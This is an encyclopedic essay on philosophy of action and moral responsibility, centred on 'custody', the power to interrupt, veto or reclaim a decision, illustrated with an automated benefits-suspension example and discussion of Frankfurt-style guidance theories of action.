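# Custody and interruptibility as conditions of agency: why the power to veto a decision matters for responsibility

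## Agency, responsibility and the moment a decision becomes final

Custody of a decision is the power to interrupt, veto or reclaim it before it becomes final. In *Delegation Is Not Distribution*, the pseudonymous essayist hn.cbp (2026) treats custody as a condition of agency, so contributing to a decision is not enough to make it one's own. This use of the word is new, but the idea that people should not be blamed for what they could not prevent is much older, and philosophers have disputed it in earnest since the late 1960s. The dispute now bears on offices where software prepares a decision and an employee approves it, because the person whose name is on the decision may have had little chance to stop it.

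### Agency

An agent, in the most general sense, is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The term can cover anything that brings about a change in something else, but philosophers usually reserve it for intentional action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave this standard conception its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s. On this view, people can also do things without meaning to. Someone who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar has still done the alerting, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light". In the same way, a clerk who clicks a button to clear a queue may also be cutting off somebody's income.

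Philosophers disagree about what makes an action intentional. On the standard theory, an action is intentional when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. Some critics reply that a person can start an action spontaneously, for no reason, and that no theory of mental causes can account for this power. David Velleman raised a different worry: people sometimes disown the motives that move them, and the standard theory then seems to leave out the agent's participation. Alfred Mele answered that such a person still participates, but defectively. Their disagreement is about how people relate to their own motives, not about whether they have the power to stop the action. For shared and automated decisions, the relevant sense of participation is simply contributing to a decision, whether or not one could have stopped it.

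### Three senses of "responsible"

In *Agency and Responsibility* (2019), Pamela Hieronymi sorts the everyday uses of the word "responsibility". To say that extreme heat was responsible for an engine failure means only that the heat caused it. Other uses concern jobs. "Feeding the dog is my responsibility" tells us whose task it is, but not who did what. Apart from jobs, three senses matter here: having caused something, being open to blame for it, and having a duty to answer for it.

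Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. A young child can cause an accident without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. If an adult flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, her blameworthiness is in doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*.

"Blame" is used in at least two senses. In ordinary speech, blaming John for a mess means finding him at fault because something he did or failed to do foreseeably caused it. He may then have to clean up or pay a fine. Many philosophers, following P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", instead call a person blameworthy when he is a fitting target of resentment or indignation, attitudes that respond to ill will or indifference. A driver who finds a nail in his tyre is annoyed, but he feels resentment if he finds that someone slashed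 it. Hieronymi thinks "blame" is a poor label for such attitudes and denies that they are penalties, since nobody can adopt resentment at will. The difference between the two senses matters for any attempt to tie blame to the power to stop. It seems unfair to fine a person who had no adequate opportunity to avoid the violation, but it is much less obvious that resentment requires such an opportunity, because a person can show contempt in doing something he could not have avoided.

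A person can have a duty to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. In *Answering for Crime*, Antony Duff (2007) bases a theory of criminal law on the distinction between liability and responsibility, which he understands as being answerable to those with the standing to call one to account. Maximilian Kiener (2024) goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that a person must answer for a harm if he caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if he was in no way at fault. Kiener borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver, driving with all due care, runs over a child through bad luck. The parents may still demand an account from him. "I did my best, but I failed" might be enough, but dismissing the death as nothing to do with him would be disrespectful and would harm the family further.

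David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment of the driver's. Kiener argues that his own view best explains what people expect from the driver, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for it. Kiener (2025) has since treated the case at book length. If Kiener is right, someone can be answerable for a harm that was beyond their control.

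### What blame requires

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if she acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and was aware of the right things (the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second condition with John, who presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

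John may have had to be aware of four things to be to blame: what he was doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers dispute the details of each. Some hold, for example, that he must have foreseen a broken arm in particular, and others that he need only have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. Awareness of alternatives is the most contested. Neil Levy argues that we can blame people only if they believed they had another option. Carolina Sartorio replies that people can be to blame even if they knew they had no other option, provided that this knowledge did not interfere with their deliberation.

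Ignorance does not always excuse. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that warned of the treadmill, most philosophers would blame him for Mary's injury because of that earlier carelessness. Tracing, as this is called, grounds responsibility for an outcome in an earlier act over which the person did have control. But if blame always requires awareness, John is to blame for throwing out the booklet only if he realised at the time that this was wrong and what it might lead to. Careless people seldom realise this, and some philosophers conclude that we blame one another far too often. Their opponents answer that the person need not be thinking of the relevant belief at the time. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food still seems blameworthy. Much routine approval of files is similar, because the people doing it know the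 risks well but are not thinking about them.

### The principle of alternate possibilities

The most familiar version of the control condition is the principle of alternate possibilities, under which a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). He remarked that almost nobody seemed inclined to question it, then argued that it is false, using the case of a hidden intervener who never needs to intervene.

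People seem to be to blame for an action only if they could have done otherwise. This principle is appealing because it fits common excuses such as "I had no choice" and "I couldn't help it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes a man called Kurt who steals a colleague's lunch. We blame Kurt until we learn that a bully coerced him or that a neurological disorder compelled him. The maxim that "ought" implies "can" also supports the principle. If Kurt is to blame, he ought to have left the lunch alone, and if he ought to have left it alone, he could have. So if he is to blame, he could have done otherwise. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise, and Hieronymi rejects the maxim. She points out that many people reach adulthood selfish or callous, without the capacities they would need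 to meet moral demands, and that the demands still apply to them.

Here, "could" means that an action is in the agent's power. A skydiver who has jumped does not have the power to float in midair, even though floating is logically possible. The agent's own sense of what she can do doesn't settle the question either. A smoker may feel sure that he can resist a cigarette when he cannot, or feel helpless when a little effort would be enough.

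The principle has a counterpart for outcomes, under which a person is responsible for a consequence of his action only if he could have prevented it. A person may be able to act differently without being able to prevent the outcome. A committee member, for example, can vote against a motion that passes anyway. Being able to withhold one's own support is therefore not enough for custody, which requires the power to stop the decision.

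### Interrupting, vetoing and reclaiming

Interrupting a process means halting it while its outcome is still open, vetoing means blocking an outcome, and reclaiming means taking back a decision one had handed to someone or something else. People often hold these powers together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others.

A committee chair who may adjourn a meeting before a vote can interrupt the decision. If the members return the next day determined to pass the motion, she cannot block it, and she cannot take the decision back because it was never hers. A head of state who may refuse to sign bills can block a finished bill but cannot halt the debate that produces it. A shareholder who has given someone else the right to cast her vote can withdraw that right before the company meets. She then regains her own vote, one among thousands, but she still cannot suspend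 the meeting or defeat the resolution.

Reclaiming a decision can restore a person's part in it without giving her any control over the result. Interrupting a decision gives people more time, but this helps little unless somebody is able to use it.

### The point of finality

None of these powers lasts past the point of finality, after which nobody in the process can stop or undo the decision. The skydiver reaches it when she leaves the plane. Decisions in institutions usually reach it more slowly, and often with nobody watching, as when a payment run closes or a notice period ends.

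Every veto has a deadline because to veto an outcome is to prevent it, and once the outcome has come about, only repair, compensation or apology is possible. The deadline can fall no later than the point of finality, but a particular person's deadline may fall well before it if her authority lapses early or her instruction takes time to arrive. There is also an earliest point at which a veto is possible. Frankfurt noted that reaching a decision involves earlier and later phases, and that the earlier ones are not yet part of the decision. Someone who steps in during those earlier phases therefore forestalls a decision rather than overturning one.

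Suppose a benefits agency uses software that compares claims with employment records. The software flags one woman's claim because a record still shows her in a job she left months ago. A caseworker reads the flag and approves a suspension. Her payment will stop seven days later unless someone at the agency cancels the suspension first.

| Who | Part in the decision | Power to stop it | Until when |
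|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | Wrote the matching rule | Could have changed the rule; none over this claim once flagged | The moment of the flag |
| Agency director | Chose to use the software | Can reclaim: withdraw the claim from the system and have staff decide it afresh | End of day six, as a withdrawal takes a day to reach the system |
| Caseworker | Approved the suspension | Can veto: refuse approval, or cancel afterwards | End of day seven |
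| Supervisor | None | Can interrupt by pausing the seven-day clock, or veto by cancelling | End of day seven |
| Payments office | Carries out the suspension | None | Never |
| Claimant | Made the claim | None; can only ask staff to cancel | Never |

The two middle columns do not match, because the payments office takes part but cannot stop anything, while the supervisor can stop the suspension but has had no part in it. The list is not unusually long. For a single fatal crash of a self-driving vehicle, Kiener counts software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

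The decision becomes final at the end of day seven. A tribunal outside the agency might later order it to pay the arrears, but the woman would not get the money in time for the rent. Whether a decision can be undone therefore depends on how we describe it. "Withholding the money" is reversible for months, but "withholding the money when the rent was due" is not.

The three senses of responsibility also have to be assessed separately in this case. The engineers, the director and the caseworker all helped cause the suspension. Whether the caseworker is open to blame depends on what she knew about the record, or would have known had she checked it. On Kiener's view, people at the agency may owe the woman an answer even if they all took reasonable care.

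In a variant of this example, the cancel function has failed without anyone knowing, and the software would have suspended the claim even if the caseworker had refused. She approves the suspension without looking at the record, because she dislikes the claimant. Peter van Inwagen has a principle that would clear her of responsibility for the stopped payment. As *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes it, an agent is responsible for a fact only if he "was once able" to act so that it would not have been a fact. Because of the word "once", the caseworker in the original example could not escape responsibility by pointing out on day eight that it was too late, since she had been able to cancel for a week. In the variant, she was never able to prevent the suspension. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take the opposite view in *The Inevitable*, that a person who freely brings something about may be responsible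 for it even though he could not have prevented it. The two views differ on whether responsibility requires the power to stop an outcome or only a part in bringing it about.

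## The claim that agency requires custody of a decision

*Delegation Is Not Distribution*, an essay of a few pages that hn.cbp published on 5 February 2026, makes custody a condition of agency. It offers no cases or data, and does not engage with Frankfurt, van Inwagen or anyone else who has disputed the link between responsibility and the power to do otherwise. Nor does it mention scholars of automated decisions, although Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, had already asked how people could keep meaningful agency in automated systems. The essay is still worth examining closely because it states without qualification an idea that more careful writers tend to hedge.

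The essay builds on a series by the same author called "Agency in the Age of Algorithms". One paper in the series, *Behavior Is Not Agency*, starts from the observation that people could once infer an agent from behaviour, because each act came from someone whom others could question and punish. Software that classifies and recommends breaks this link. The result is "action without ownership", in which decisions take effect but nobody is in a position to answer for them. The later essay introduces custody to explain how that ownership is lost.

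### The argument in steps

hn.cbp's target is a familiar piece of reassurance. Engineers design a system, managers approve it, staff use it and a committee reviews the results, so although no one person decides, everyone shares the responsibility. The reply rests on five premises:

1. A person can take part in a decision without having custody of it.
2. When people distribute a decision, each of them keeps custody. When they delegate it to a system that none of them can fully interrupt, they all lose custody.
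3. Approving a system's output does not amount to custody.
4. People who delegate a task for long enough lose the ability to take it back.
5. A group is responsible for an outcome only if it could, as a group, have decided otherwise.

From the claim that agency requires custody, hn.cbp concludes that a delegated decision has no agent, whether a person or a group, and that responsibility for it is "orphaned". The conclusion about responsibility also depends on the assumption that only those with agency over a decision can be responsible for it, and the essay does not defend this assumption.

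Participation is easy to distinguish from custody. The payments office in the benefits example carries out the suspension but cannot stop it. The contrast between distribution and delegation is harder to apply. The director, the caseworker and the supervisor can each stop the suspension, so the agency has not delegated it in hn.cbp's sense. But the agency hasn't distributed it either, because the payments office takes part and cannot stop it. Most offices are probably like this. Even a simple majority vote fails the test for distribution, since a single member usually cannot stop the motion.

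hn.cbp also uses "delegation" in an unusual sense, to mean handing over a decision and keeping no means of stopping it. In law, people who delegate a power often keep the right to take it back. When the U.S. Treasury Department (2003) delegated authority over customs revenue to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Treasury Secretary reserved the right to rescind or modify the order at any time. Gelblum, in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, sees no constitutional problem in delegating tasks to civil servants so long as they act merely as agents of a properly appointed officer. hn.cbp's argument does not cover arrangements like these. Finding out whether an agency has delegated a decision in hn.cbp's sense requires examining the agency's controls, because the use of software alone does not show it.

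The premise about approval is aimed at the phrase "human in the loop", which describes a system that needs a person to check or approve its output. hn.cbp complains that such people can intervene only within narrow limits that others have fixed in advance. That complaint is decisive where the cancel function has failed, as in the variant of the benefits example. But hn.cbp also complains that these people validate judgments they did not originate, which does not show that they lack custody. The caseworker validates such judgments even when her cancel button works, as does a head of state who signs a bill, and both have custody by hn.cbp's own definition.

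They may lack authorship. *The Decision No One Authored* distinguishes control, which concerns a person's relation to the system's operation, from authorship, which concerns her relation to the "evaluative frame" that turns the operation into an action. On this rival diagnosis, a better cancel button would not help much if nobody at the agency had ever judged whether a mismatched record is a good enough reason to stop someone's income.

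hn.cbp claims that long delegation is irreversible because knowledge and skill fade until the system's output becomes the baseline and any departure from it seems irrational. This is an empirical claim, but the essay cites none of the studies of skill loss that bear on it. The claim also seems to conflict with the definition of delegation, because if delegating removes custody at once, there is no custody left to lose gradually. Both can be true if we separate a single decision from the function of making such decisions. An agency might be unable to stop any one suspension but still able to scrap the software and go back to caseworkers, until everyone who knows how to assess a claim has retired.

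The premise about groups is the principle of alternate possibilities, applied to a group instead of a person. hn.cbp gives no argument for it, and Frankfurt's objection, if it works for individuals, may well work for groups too. hn.cbp also weakens the conclusion by conceding that people answer for outcomes they could not have prevented "without rejecting the system entirely". A group that can reject the system entirely can decide otherwise. If rejection counts as custody, orphaned responsibility is much rarer than the essay suggests. If it does not count, perhaps because it demands too much of the group, then hn.cbp needs to explain how demanding a way out can be before it no longer counts as one.

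In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective choices, to describe more exactly what a group can still do. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to do so. In a five-member committee that decides by majority, each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal decisive coalition. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux also count it as a loss of agency when people leave decision-making roles or when AI systems shape which options reach them.

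One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This doesn't quite measure custody, because a committee that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee, yet every member can stop any decision. Custody depends on whether the model's final coalition includes any people.

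### Four readings of the claim

"Agency requires custody" can mean that custody is necessary for agency, or that it is necessary for responsibility. hn.cbp sometimes seems to treat custody as sufficient as well, and at other times as something institutions ought to provide. These claims need different support and give different results when applied to the benefits agency.

Custody is not necessary for agency in the usual philosophical sense. A payments clerk who enters the suspension acts intentionally and for reasons, even though she could not prevent it. Laitinen notes in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time* that agency is often defined as the power to bring about and prevent change, which sounds closer to custody. But someone can have that power in general without having it over everything she helps to bring about. The claim is more plausible if it concerns agency over a particular decision.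 On that reading, the clerk is the agent of her data entry but not of the suspension, while the caseworker may be the agent of both her approval and the suspension. Frankfurt himself later defended a related view about bodily movements, that a person may guide a movement just by being ready and able to intervene.

If custody is necessary for responsibility, the clerk is not to blame for the missed rent, and neither is the spiteful caseworker in the variant. Van Inwagen would accept that result for the stopped payment, but Fischer and Ravizza would reject it. The claim is even weaker for the duty to answer, since Kiener's lorry driver owes the parents an account of a death he could not have avoided. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) likewise holds that ethics is partly about taking responsibility for what remains after a choice. An AI agent can simulate regret, but it cannot bear a sanction,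 repair the damage or ask forgiveness, so anyone who treats it as a moral person mistakes a persuasive performance for accountability.

The essay's companion pieces also support this view. *Human-AI Hybridity Is Not New. Whats New Is the Disappearance of Accountability* (hn.cbp, 2026) complains that responsibility has become "ambient", spread over engineers, operators and institutions, none of whom can claim it. It proposes that humans should "remain structurally required to answer for what systems do". If any kind of responsibility requires custody, that requirement is unfair to the people it falls on. It makes sense only if people can answer for a decision without having custody of it, or if institutions give custody back before they demand an answer.

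Custody alone is plainly not sufficient. The supervisor could cancel the suspension at any time in the seven days, but if she has never heard of the claim, she is not an agent of the suspension, and she is to blame only if she ought to have looked. When hn.cbp writes that distribution "preserves agency", this may mean only that taking part and having custody are enough together. That fits the caseworker fairly well as an account of agency. As an account of blame, it fails if the record on her screen is wrong in a way she could not have discovered, because she would then have full power to cancel but would not meet the knowledge condition.

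The claim holds up best as advice about institutions. A benefits agency has good reason to make sure somebody can stop a wrongful suspension, regardless of who would be to blame if nobody did. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise on staff. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes work on "agency audits", which would estimate how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He now sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

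hn.cbp admits that distribution costs meetings, disagreement and delay. There is another cost, which the essay does not consider. A veto favours whoever does best when nothing happens. When the agency wants to suspend a payment, that is the claimant. When she first applies, every extra official with a veto is one more person who can leave her without money.

### Whose custody, over what, and until when

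An institution that wanted to follow this advice would have to decide who should hold custody, but hn.cbp refers only to "participants". The essay ends with the hope that "experience can still say no before action locks in". In the benefits example, the relevant experience belongs to the claimant, who knows that she left the job months ago but cannot stop the decision. Three officials have custody of it, and all of them may know less about her case than she does.

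It is also unclear what an agent must have custody of. Strandburg (2019) separates the people who set a system's goals from those who develop its criteria and those who apply the criteria to cases, and describes responsibility as "delegated and distributed" among them. The caseworker can cancel this woman's suspension but has no say over the matching rule that flagged her claim and will flag the next thousand claimants. Changing that rule is up to the engineers, who have no power to cancel the suspension.

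People can use this vagueness to reassure themselves. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur imagines someone handing over the upkeep of friendships one step at a time. The person first delegates the remembering, reasoning that the real decision is what to write. They then delegate the writing, reasoning that the real decision is whether to send it, and before long they delegate the sending too. At every step but the last, they can truthfully claim to have kept the decision that matters.

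It also matters when a person must have custody. The engineers could have changed the rule at any point before the flag. If that counts as custody of the suspension, almost everyone who builds a system has custody of what it does. If custody has to last until the point of finality, even the director lacks it, because her power to withdraw the claim ends a day earlier. *Binding, Irreversibility, and the Loss of Neutral Return*, a preprint on AI-mediated decisions, places commitment at the moment when the system can no longer carry on as though it had never produced the output, rather than at execution or irreversibility. Applied to people, this threshold would make the flag itself the turning point. The caseworker has seven days to cancel, but she can no longer see the claim as unquestioned, and refusing to suspend it now means overruling the software.

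### Agency as irrevocable commitment

A week after hn.cbp's essay, an independent researcher proposed nearly the opposite view. *Agency Under Irreversible Time* (2026), a preprint, defines agency as the capacity to bind oneself irreversibly. The researcher argues that it is incoherent to identify agency with having open alternatives, because choices that matter constrain what comes after them and nobody can undo them without loss. On this view, deciding only weighs possibilities, and acting closes them off. The more strongly and lastingly a person can bind herself, the more agency and the less freedom, in the sense of open options, she has. The researcher accepts this consequence and calls it a paradox.

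The proposal has much in its favor. A person who could take back everything she did would hardly be doing anything. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) similarly argues that we construct our own agency by treating promises as binding, even though they narrow our later choices. Someone who has promised to pick up a friend can't spend the afternoon reading, even if she later wants to. Michael Bratman's work on planning also supports the proposal. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* reports his argument that people who could not follow through on their intentions would be unable to pursue any project that extends over time.

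Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that American political appointees are particularly likely to delegate authority to like-minded civil servants in the last months of an administration, before the other party's appointees arrive. Legal doctrine and interest groups can make these delegations hard to reverse, which is part of their appeal. For hn.cbp, agency disappears when people delegate in a way they cannot reverse, yet these appointees use such delegation to get their way after they leave office. Because they bind their successors rather than themselves, the example counts against hn.cbp more clearly than it supports the rival definition.

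The two accounts can be combined. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Until he was tied, he could have called the plan off, so he had custody of the decision to be bound, and he used it to give up custody of the decisions that followed. Suppose the director of the benefits agency signs an irrevocable contract that lets software settle every claim for ten years. On either account, she has agency over the signing, but she has no power over a claim that comes up in year eight. If she is responsible for that claim, it is by tracing her responsibility back to the signing, and the case for doing so depends on what she could foresee when she signed.

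Where the accounts do conflict, irreversibility looks like a poor measure of agency. A gambler who loses his house on a single bet has bound himself more firmly than a woman who visits her mother every Sunday for twenty years, but it would be strange to call him more of an agent. Bratman's argument requires only intentions stable enough to last until the time to act, not irrevocable commitments. In *Making Up One's Self* (2002), Luca Ferrero argues that a commitment determines what a person does only if she renews it at the time of action by making the original decision again. If he is right, the daughter's visits were separate decisions, and she could have stayed at home on any of those Sundays.

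## Being ready to intervene as the mark of action

Custody resembles an older idea in the philosophy of action, where several theories since the late 1970s have given a central role to an unused power to intervene. These theories address a more basic question than who owns a shared decision, namely what distinguishes the things people do, such as waving, from the things that merely happen to them, such as shivering. The difference is hard to define. One answer is that a movement is a person's own action if she stands ready to step in and change it.

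### The climber

On the standard theory, whether a movement is an action depends on what causes it. In Donald Davidson's version, someone flips a switch intentionally only if a desire (for light, say) and a belief that flipping the switch will satisfy it cause her to do so. Theories of this kind are possibly the most widely accepted accounts of intentional action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

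Davidson himself noticed a difficulty and illustrated it with a climber, whom *Agentially Controlled Action* (Hendrickx, 2023) calls Carl. Carl is tired of holding the rope that keeps his friend from falling down a cliff, and he forms the intention to let go. The thought horrifies him so much that he trembles, and the rope slips out of his hands. Carl's intention caused the movement he intended, but he lost his grip on the rope rather than letting go of it.

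Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come after the action, as in a second example from *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013). A man shoots at his enemy, and the shot kills her only because it wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her. He fired the gun intentionally, but it would be odd to say that he intentionally shot her dead.

Causal theorists usually reply that the mental states must cause the movement in the right way. Helen Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, objects that nobody has explained what the right way is without running into new counterexamples or arguing in a circle. She suspects that the phrase sometimes means only that the agent was the source of the movement, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

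Di Nucci thinks both stories work because control is missing. Carl cannot control his trembling, and nobody can control wild pigs. If so, control is part of our ordinary idea of intentional action. He admits that a theory need not therefore list control as a separate condition, since causal theorists may be able to account for it in their own terms. Many have tried, and in later causal theories, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, intentions guide an action as well as start it. The climber example therefore makes it hard to defend a causal theory that ignores what happens during the movement, though it does not refute every causal theory.

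### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action when the person guides it as it happens, whatever caused it.

Frankfurt explained guidance in two steps. Behaviour is purposive when some mechanism is ready to correct it if other forces threaten to throw it off course. The correction must come from a source separate from those forces. If a swirl of wind blows a kite sideways and then back, the wind explains both movements, so the kite's flight is not purposive. Pupils that widen as the light fades do behave purposively, but a reflex controls them. For a purposive movement to be an action, the person herself must guide it. Frankfurt said little about what makes a mechanism the person's own, which caused problems later.

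A person can guide a movement without ever correcting it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he touches neither the brake nor the wheel. The car still moves under his guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt applied the same reasoning to the movements of a person's body, which may also need no correction.

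Di Nucci has a theoretical reason for wanting control to be passive in this way. If acting meant controlling a movement, and controlling a movement were itself an action, the definition of action would be circular.

Guidance is close to custody, but a person can have one without the other. Frankfurt's driver must be able to keep the car heading where he wants it to go, which may call for steering but never for stopping. Suppose the payments office in the benefits example may rerun a suspension that fails to go through, but may not cancel one. Its staff would then guide the suspension in something like Frankfurt's sense without having custody of it.

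### Stopping, continuing and knowing

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), which Hendrickx quotes at length, Steward adds the power to stop to the account. Her movements as she dances are hers, she argues, because she has an ongoing capacity to "prevent altogether, stop in its tracks, reverse, alter" or otherwise affect them. She doesn't have to supervise every step, so long as she could bring any step under direct supervision at any instant.

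This is part of Steward's larger view that agents settle what happens. She argues that a person's desires and decisions, however strong or firm, are not enough to get her body moving. The person still has to act, and until she does, it remains open whether she will. Steward calls the power to do a thing or not to do it a two-way power. If the past and the laws of nature had already fixed every movement, nobody could have such a power, so she concludes that there can be no agents in a deterministic world. That is a very large conclusion to draw from how people ordinarily think about agents, and Steward accepts that this way of thinking might turn out to be confused.

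Steward's condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it does not require that an agent could have refrained from what she did under every description. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but it can still vary its route, its speed and where it crouches. For Steward, this is enough to make the stalking the cat's action. By the same standard, a payments clerk who has no choice about entering a suspension still acts if she could have typed a little more slowly, even though she has no control over whether the claimant gets her money.

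Yair Levy (not the Neil Levy who writes about blame) states a stricter condition. His *Intentional action first* (2013) treats intentional action as basic and uses it to explain other kinds of action, such as absent-minded walking. As Hendrickx quotes the condition, something is a person's action at a given time if and only if she has, at that time, both the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop and continue the movements involved. A man whose foot is jammed against the accelerator has the capacity to lift it, but not the opportunity. The condition also requires the power to continue, which few people have over sneezing, even though many can stifle a sneeze.

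Levy comes closer to custody than Frankfurt does because Levy requires an opportunity at a particular time. But custody requires only the power to stop. The supervisor at the benefits agency can cancel a suspension, yet if the caseworker cancels it first, the supervisor may be unable to keep it going, so in Levy's terms she has half the power an agent needs.

None of these conditions concerns what the agent knows about her movements. *Automatic Actions* (2011), also by Di Nucci, builds on guidance to explain intentional action, and adds that the agent must be someone who could reasonably be expected to know, or find out, what she is doing under the relevant description. Suppose I dial an unfamiliar number and reach a friend, because the phone company assigned it to him yesterday. I guided my fingers, but I did not intentionally call my friend. Had I recognised the number, I would have called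 him intentionally with the same movements.

The addition rules out lucky calls, but it seems to let in careless mistakes. Kevin Falvey describes a man who is trying to make Irish Breakfast tea but spoons Darjeeling into the pot. If the tins are clearly labelled, we can reasonably expect him to notice, and he could stop at once, but he is still making Darjeeling by mistake. What a person can reasonably be expected to find out is a good test of whether she was careless, and so perhaps of whether she is to blame, but a poor test of what she intended.

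### The breathing objection

All these conditions rely mainly on the power to intervene to distinguish actions from other bodily processes, and Hendrickx argues that this power is not enough. People can intervene in many bodily processes that are not their actions. Breathing is the main example, and others include swallowing, blinking and keeping their balance.

Breathing is usually automatic. Receptors in the brainstem and on large arteries monitor the blood, and centres in the brainstem adjust the depth and rhythm of each breath to keep the oxygen supply adequate. When this fails, as it may after hard exercise, the person feels out of breath and deliberately breathes more deeply. The motor cortex then helps to drive many of the same muscles. A person sitting quietly at her desk therefore relates to her breathing much as Frankfurt's driver relates to his car. She is satisfied with how it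 is going and could intervene effectively if something went wrong. If the driver is acting, she should also be acting when she breathes. But nearly everyone in this debate, including Di Nucci and Levy, treats ordinary breathing as something that merely happens.

The stricter conditions do not help, because she meets them. She can hold her breath and then resume breathing, so she can stop and continue as Levy requires. She can also reasonably be expected to know that she is breathing, which satisfies Di Nucci's condition.

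A defender could accept that breathing is an action. Hendrickx points out that people would then be acting from birth to death, even when asleep, since a sleeper with breathing trouble can wake up and take over. Someone rescued from drowning who could not override her breathing for a few minutes would stop acting and then start again, while the same centres in her brainstem kept her alive throughout. It would be strange if the brainstem's output became her action merely because another part of her brain had recovered, even though that part was doing nothing.

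Di Nucci and Levy, who both foresaw the problem, appeal instead to the limits of our control. We can avoid blinking or breathing for a while, but not indefinitely. Hendrickx replies that nobody can hold an arm in the air indefinitely either, and that a determined person could suppress swallowing or the automatic control of posture indefinitely. The second claim is doubtful, because it is hard to see how anyone could deliberately control her posture while asleep. But the appeal to limits fails for a simpler reason, which is that Levy's condition concerns what a person can do at a given time, and at this moment she can hold her breath.

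Perhaps automatic and deliberate breathing are separate processes, so that the power to breathe deliberately is not a power over automatic breathing. It is hard to say what separates them, though, because they can serve the same goal, respond to the same signals and use the same muscles. They do differ in which part of the nervous system produces them, but Frankfurt's followers cannot appeal to that without bringing back the causes they wanted to leave out.

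Hendrickx also considers whether the agent must be aware of her power to intervene. If she must have it in mind, the condition excludes too many actions, because experienced drivers change gear without thinking about what they would do if the gear stuck. But if she only has to be able to call it to mind, the condition fails to exclude breathing, since anyone can call to mind their power to intervene in it.

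Frankfurt's best reply may be that the brainstem, not the person, guides ordinary breathing, as with the widening of the pupils. But pupils have only one mechanism ready to correct them, whereas breathing has two. Deciding which of the two guides breathing seems to require asking which is actually regulating it. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a power to intervene is sufficient for action, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

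### Control as constant small interventions

Hendrickx defends the rival view that people control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, though the interventions may be tiny. The view draws on three philosophers who use research on attention and decision-making. Wayne Wu argues that acting always involves attention, because a person reaching for a glass has to select one of many possible ways to grasp it. Denis Buehler locates the agent's control in the brain's executive system, which coordinates the other systems. Chandra Sripada describes a stream of decisions, each taking a few hundred milliseconds, that lasts as long as the action.

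On this view, the coasting driver has to watch the road and judge the car's speed, or she would not know that there was no need to brake. If she closed her eyes or became absorbed in remembering an argument at work, she would no longer be in control, even with her foot near the pedal. Carl does not act, because his trembling prevents any decision from having an effect. Ordinary breathing involves no such decisions, and Hendrickx adds that merely paying attention to one's breath makes it deliberate.

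This gives the right result for breathing, but the example of the driver does not settle the matter. Frankfurt required her to be in a position to intervene effectively, and a driver with closed eyes is not. He could therefore agree that she must watch the road and say that watching is part of being ready. Whether watching also counts as intervening depends partly on how we use the word, since it has no effect on the car unless she finds a reason to brake.

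Both sides have more difficulty with cases in which someone else moves a person's body. Suppose a physiotherapist raises a patient's arm, holding it loosely enough that the patient could stop the movement at any time. The patient can intervene, but the physiotherapist is raising the arm. Critics have used this case against Frankfurt's followers, and it seems to be a problem for the rival view too. If the patient watches her arm closely and decides from moment to moment to let it rise, she is doing just what the driver does, but the movement still isn't her action.

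Absent-minded movements create the opposite problem. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) reports that several times a day he finds himself probing a gap in his teeth with his tongue. He calls this something he does, unlike the beating of his heart, although he does not do it intentionally and is normally unaware of it. If every action requires attention or decision, it is not obvious how this could be one. The probing meets Steward's condition for action, however, because he could stop as soon as he noticed.

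The view also faces the circularity that Di Nucci wanted to avoid. Sripada describes the smallest exercises of self-control as mental actions. If action requires control, we need to know what controls them. Defenders can treat these small decisions as basic and use them to explain larger actions, such as driving and deliberate breathing, but that would not yet explain action in general.

### Acts that cannot be recalled

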